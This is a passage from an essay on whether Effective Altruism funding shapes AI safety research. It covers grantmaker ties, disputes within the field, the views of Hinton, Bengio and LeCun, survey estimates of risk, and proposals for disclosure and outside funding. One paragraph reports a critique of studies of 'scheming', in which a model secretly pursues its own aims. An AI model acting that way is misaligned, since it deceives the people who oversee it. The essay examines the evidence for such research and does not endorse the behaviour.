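The paper also cites the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research, but doesn't compare it with what governments, universities and other foundations spent on AI's present harms. Campos and Schiff report that AI ethics has been unusually successful at attracting governments' attention, and that official AI strategy documents very commonly include large sections on it. So EA's money did not keep present harms off the agenda, though they might have received even more attention without it.

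There is better evidence that the people who built the field influenced which solutions it pursued. Campos and Schiff describe how the field's founders at first treated AI risk as a set of technical problems for researchers to solve. Campaigners on climate change and animal welfare treated their issues as social problems, which gave ordinary people something to do. Campos and Schiff also warn that friendships between AI safety funders and AI company staff may discourage the funders from supporting work that the companies would find too hostile. If they are right, EA's influence could make the field too gentle with the companies, which is nearly the opposite of what David Sacks alleged.

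Transformer gives examples from technical research. Dan Hendrycks called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside an AI model) "misguided" and attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Academics who study language models complained that newcomers to this work kept rediscovering existing methods because they didn't engage with mainstream conferences.

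Transformer's account is more credible because it had little to gain from criticising a field that its main funder supports. A team of researchers made a similar criticism of studies of "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own. They compared these studies to research on ape language about 50 years ago, when hopeful scientists read too much into the animals' behaviour. Most of the papers on scheming came from a small, overlapping group of people who already expected very powerful AI to arrive soon. The critics took the risk seriously and wanted better evidence for it.

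The field is less uniform than these examples suggest. Campos and Schiff describe lasting disputes over whether to pause AI development, whether Anthropic does more good than harm, and whether Open Philanthropy should ever have given money to OpenAI. People who depend on the same few donors take opposite sides. But most of them believe the danger is severe, so their disputes are better evidence of independent thinking about remedies than of independent thinking about the size of the risk.

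### Scientists from outside EA

Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's worries about AI risk matter a lot here because neither came to the subject through EA or needed its money. Their views are not entirely independent, since they worked on the same technology for decades. But Yann LeCun shared much of their scientific background and reached the opposite conclusion, so nobody could have predicted their worry from that background alone. By Barnett's test, their agreement therefore adds some evidence for the risk.

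But these three authorities are divided, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists relying on only some authorities in such cases as an error. Surveys partly avoid this problem. In AI Impacts' surveys of machine-learning researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. EA donors' support for AI Impacts may have influenced the questions, but those donors did not choose the respondents' careers.

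As AlgorithmWatch would point out, these are still personal judgements about something that has never happened, so they are poor evidence that the true figure is 5% rather than 1% or 20%. They do much more to show that the worry doesn't depend on EA's money, and they make it hard to dismiss it as one movement's obsession.

### What disclosure and outside money would fix

Researchers could help readers judge their interests and their connections to one another by disclosing their funders, past employers, any shares in AI companies, and close relatives who work for a donor. Someone who learns that four signatories depend on the same foundation can stop counting them as four separate opinions. Disclosure would take little effort, and it would be just as useful from sceptics who advise or invest in AI companies. Some readers would still commit the genetic fallacy and dismiss everything a funded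 researcher wrote, but they can already do that when a journalist uncovers the funding.

Even when researchers disclose their funding, we can't know what those who never got a grant would have found, so the field needs other funders. Transformer reports that US federal agencies have had little interest in research on making AI follow human values, so most organisations in the field turn to donors who already fear the technology. The British government's AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project in July 2025, with support from other governments, companies, investors and philanthropists. Loi and colleagues treat the project as a sign of how far the fear of superintelligence has spread. It could also make the field more independent, though AI companies and philanthropists have their own interests.

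The source of the money matters less if the same people decide who gets it. Campos and Schiff note that grantmakers in this field often need outside advisers because the proposals are technical. A new funder that asks the usual experts for advice will probably support the usual researchers. It could instead pay a university group with no ties to the field to repeat the best-known experiments on scheming and publish the results, whatever they are.

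Nobody can repeat an extinction in a laboratory, so readers will still have to judge forecasts of it partly by who is making them.
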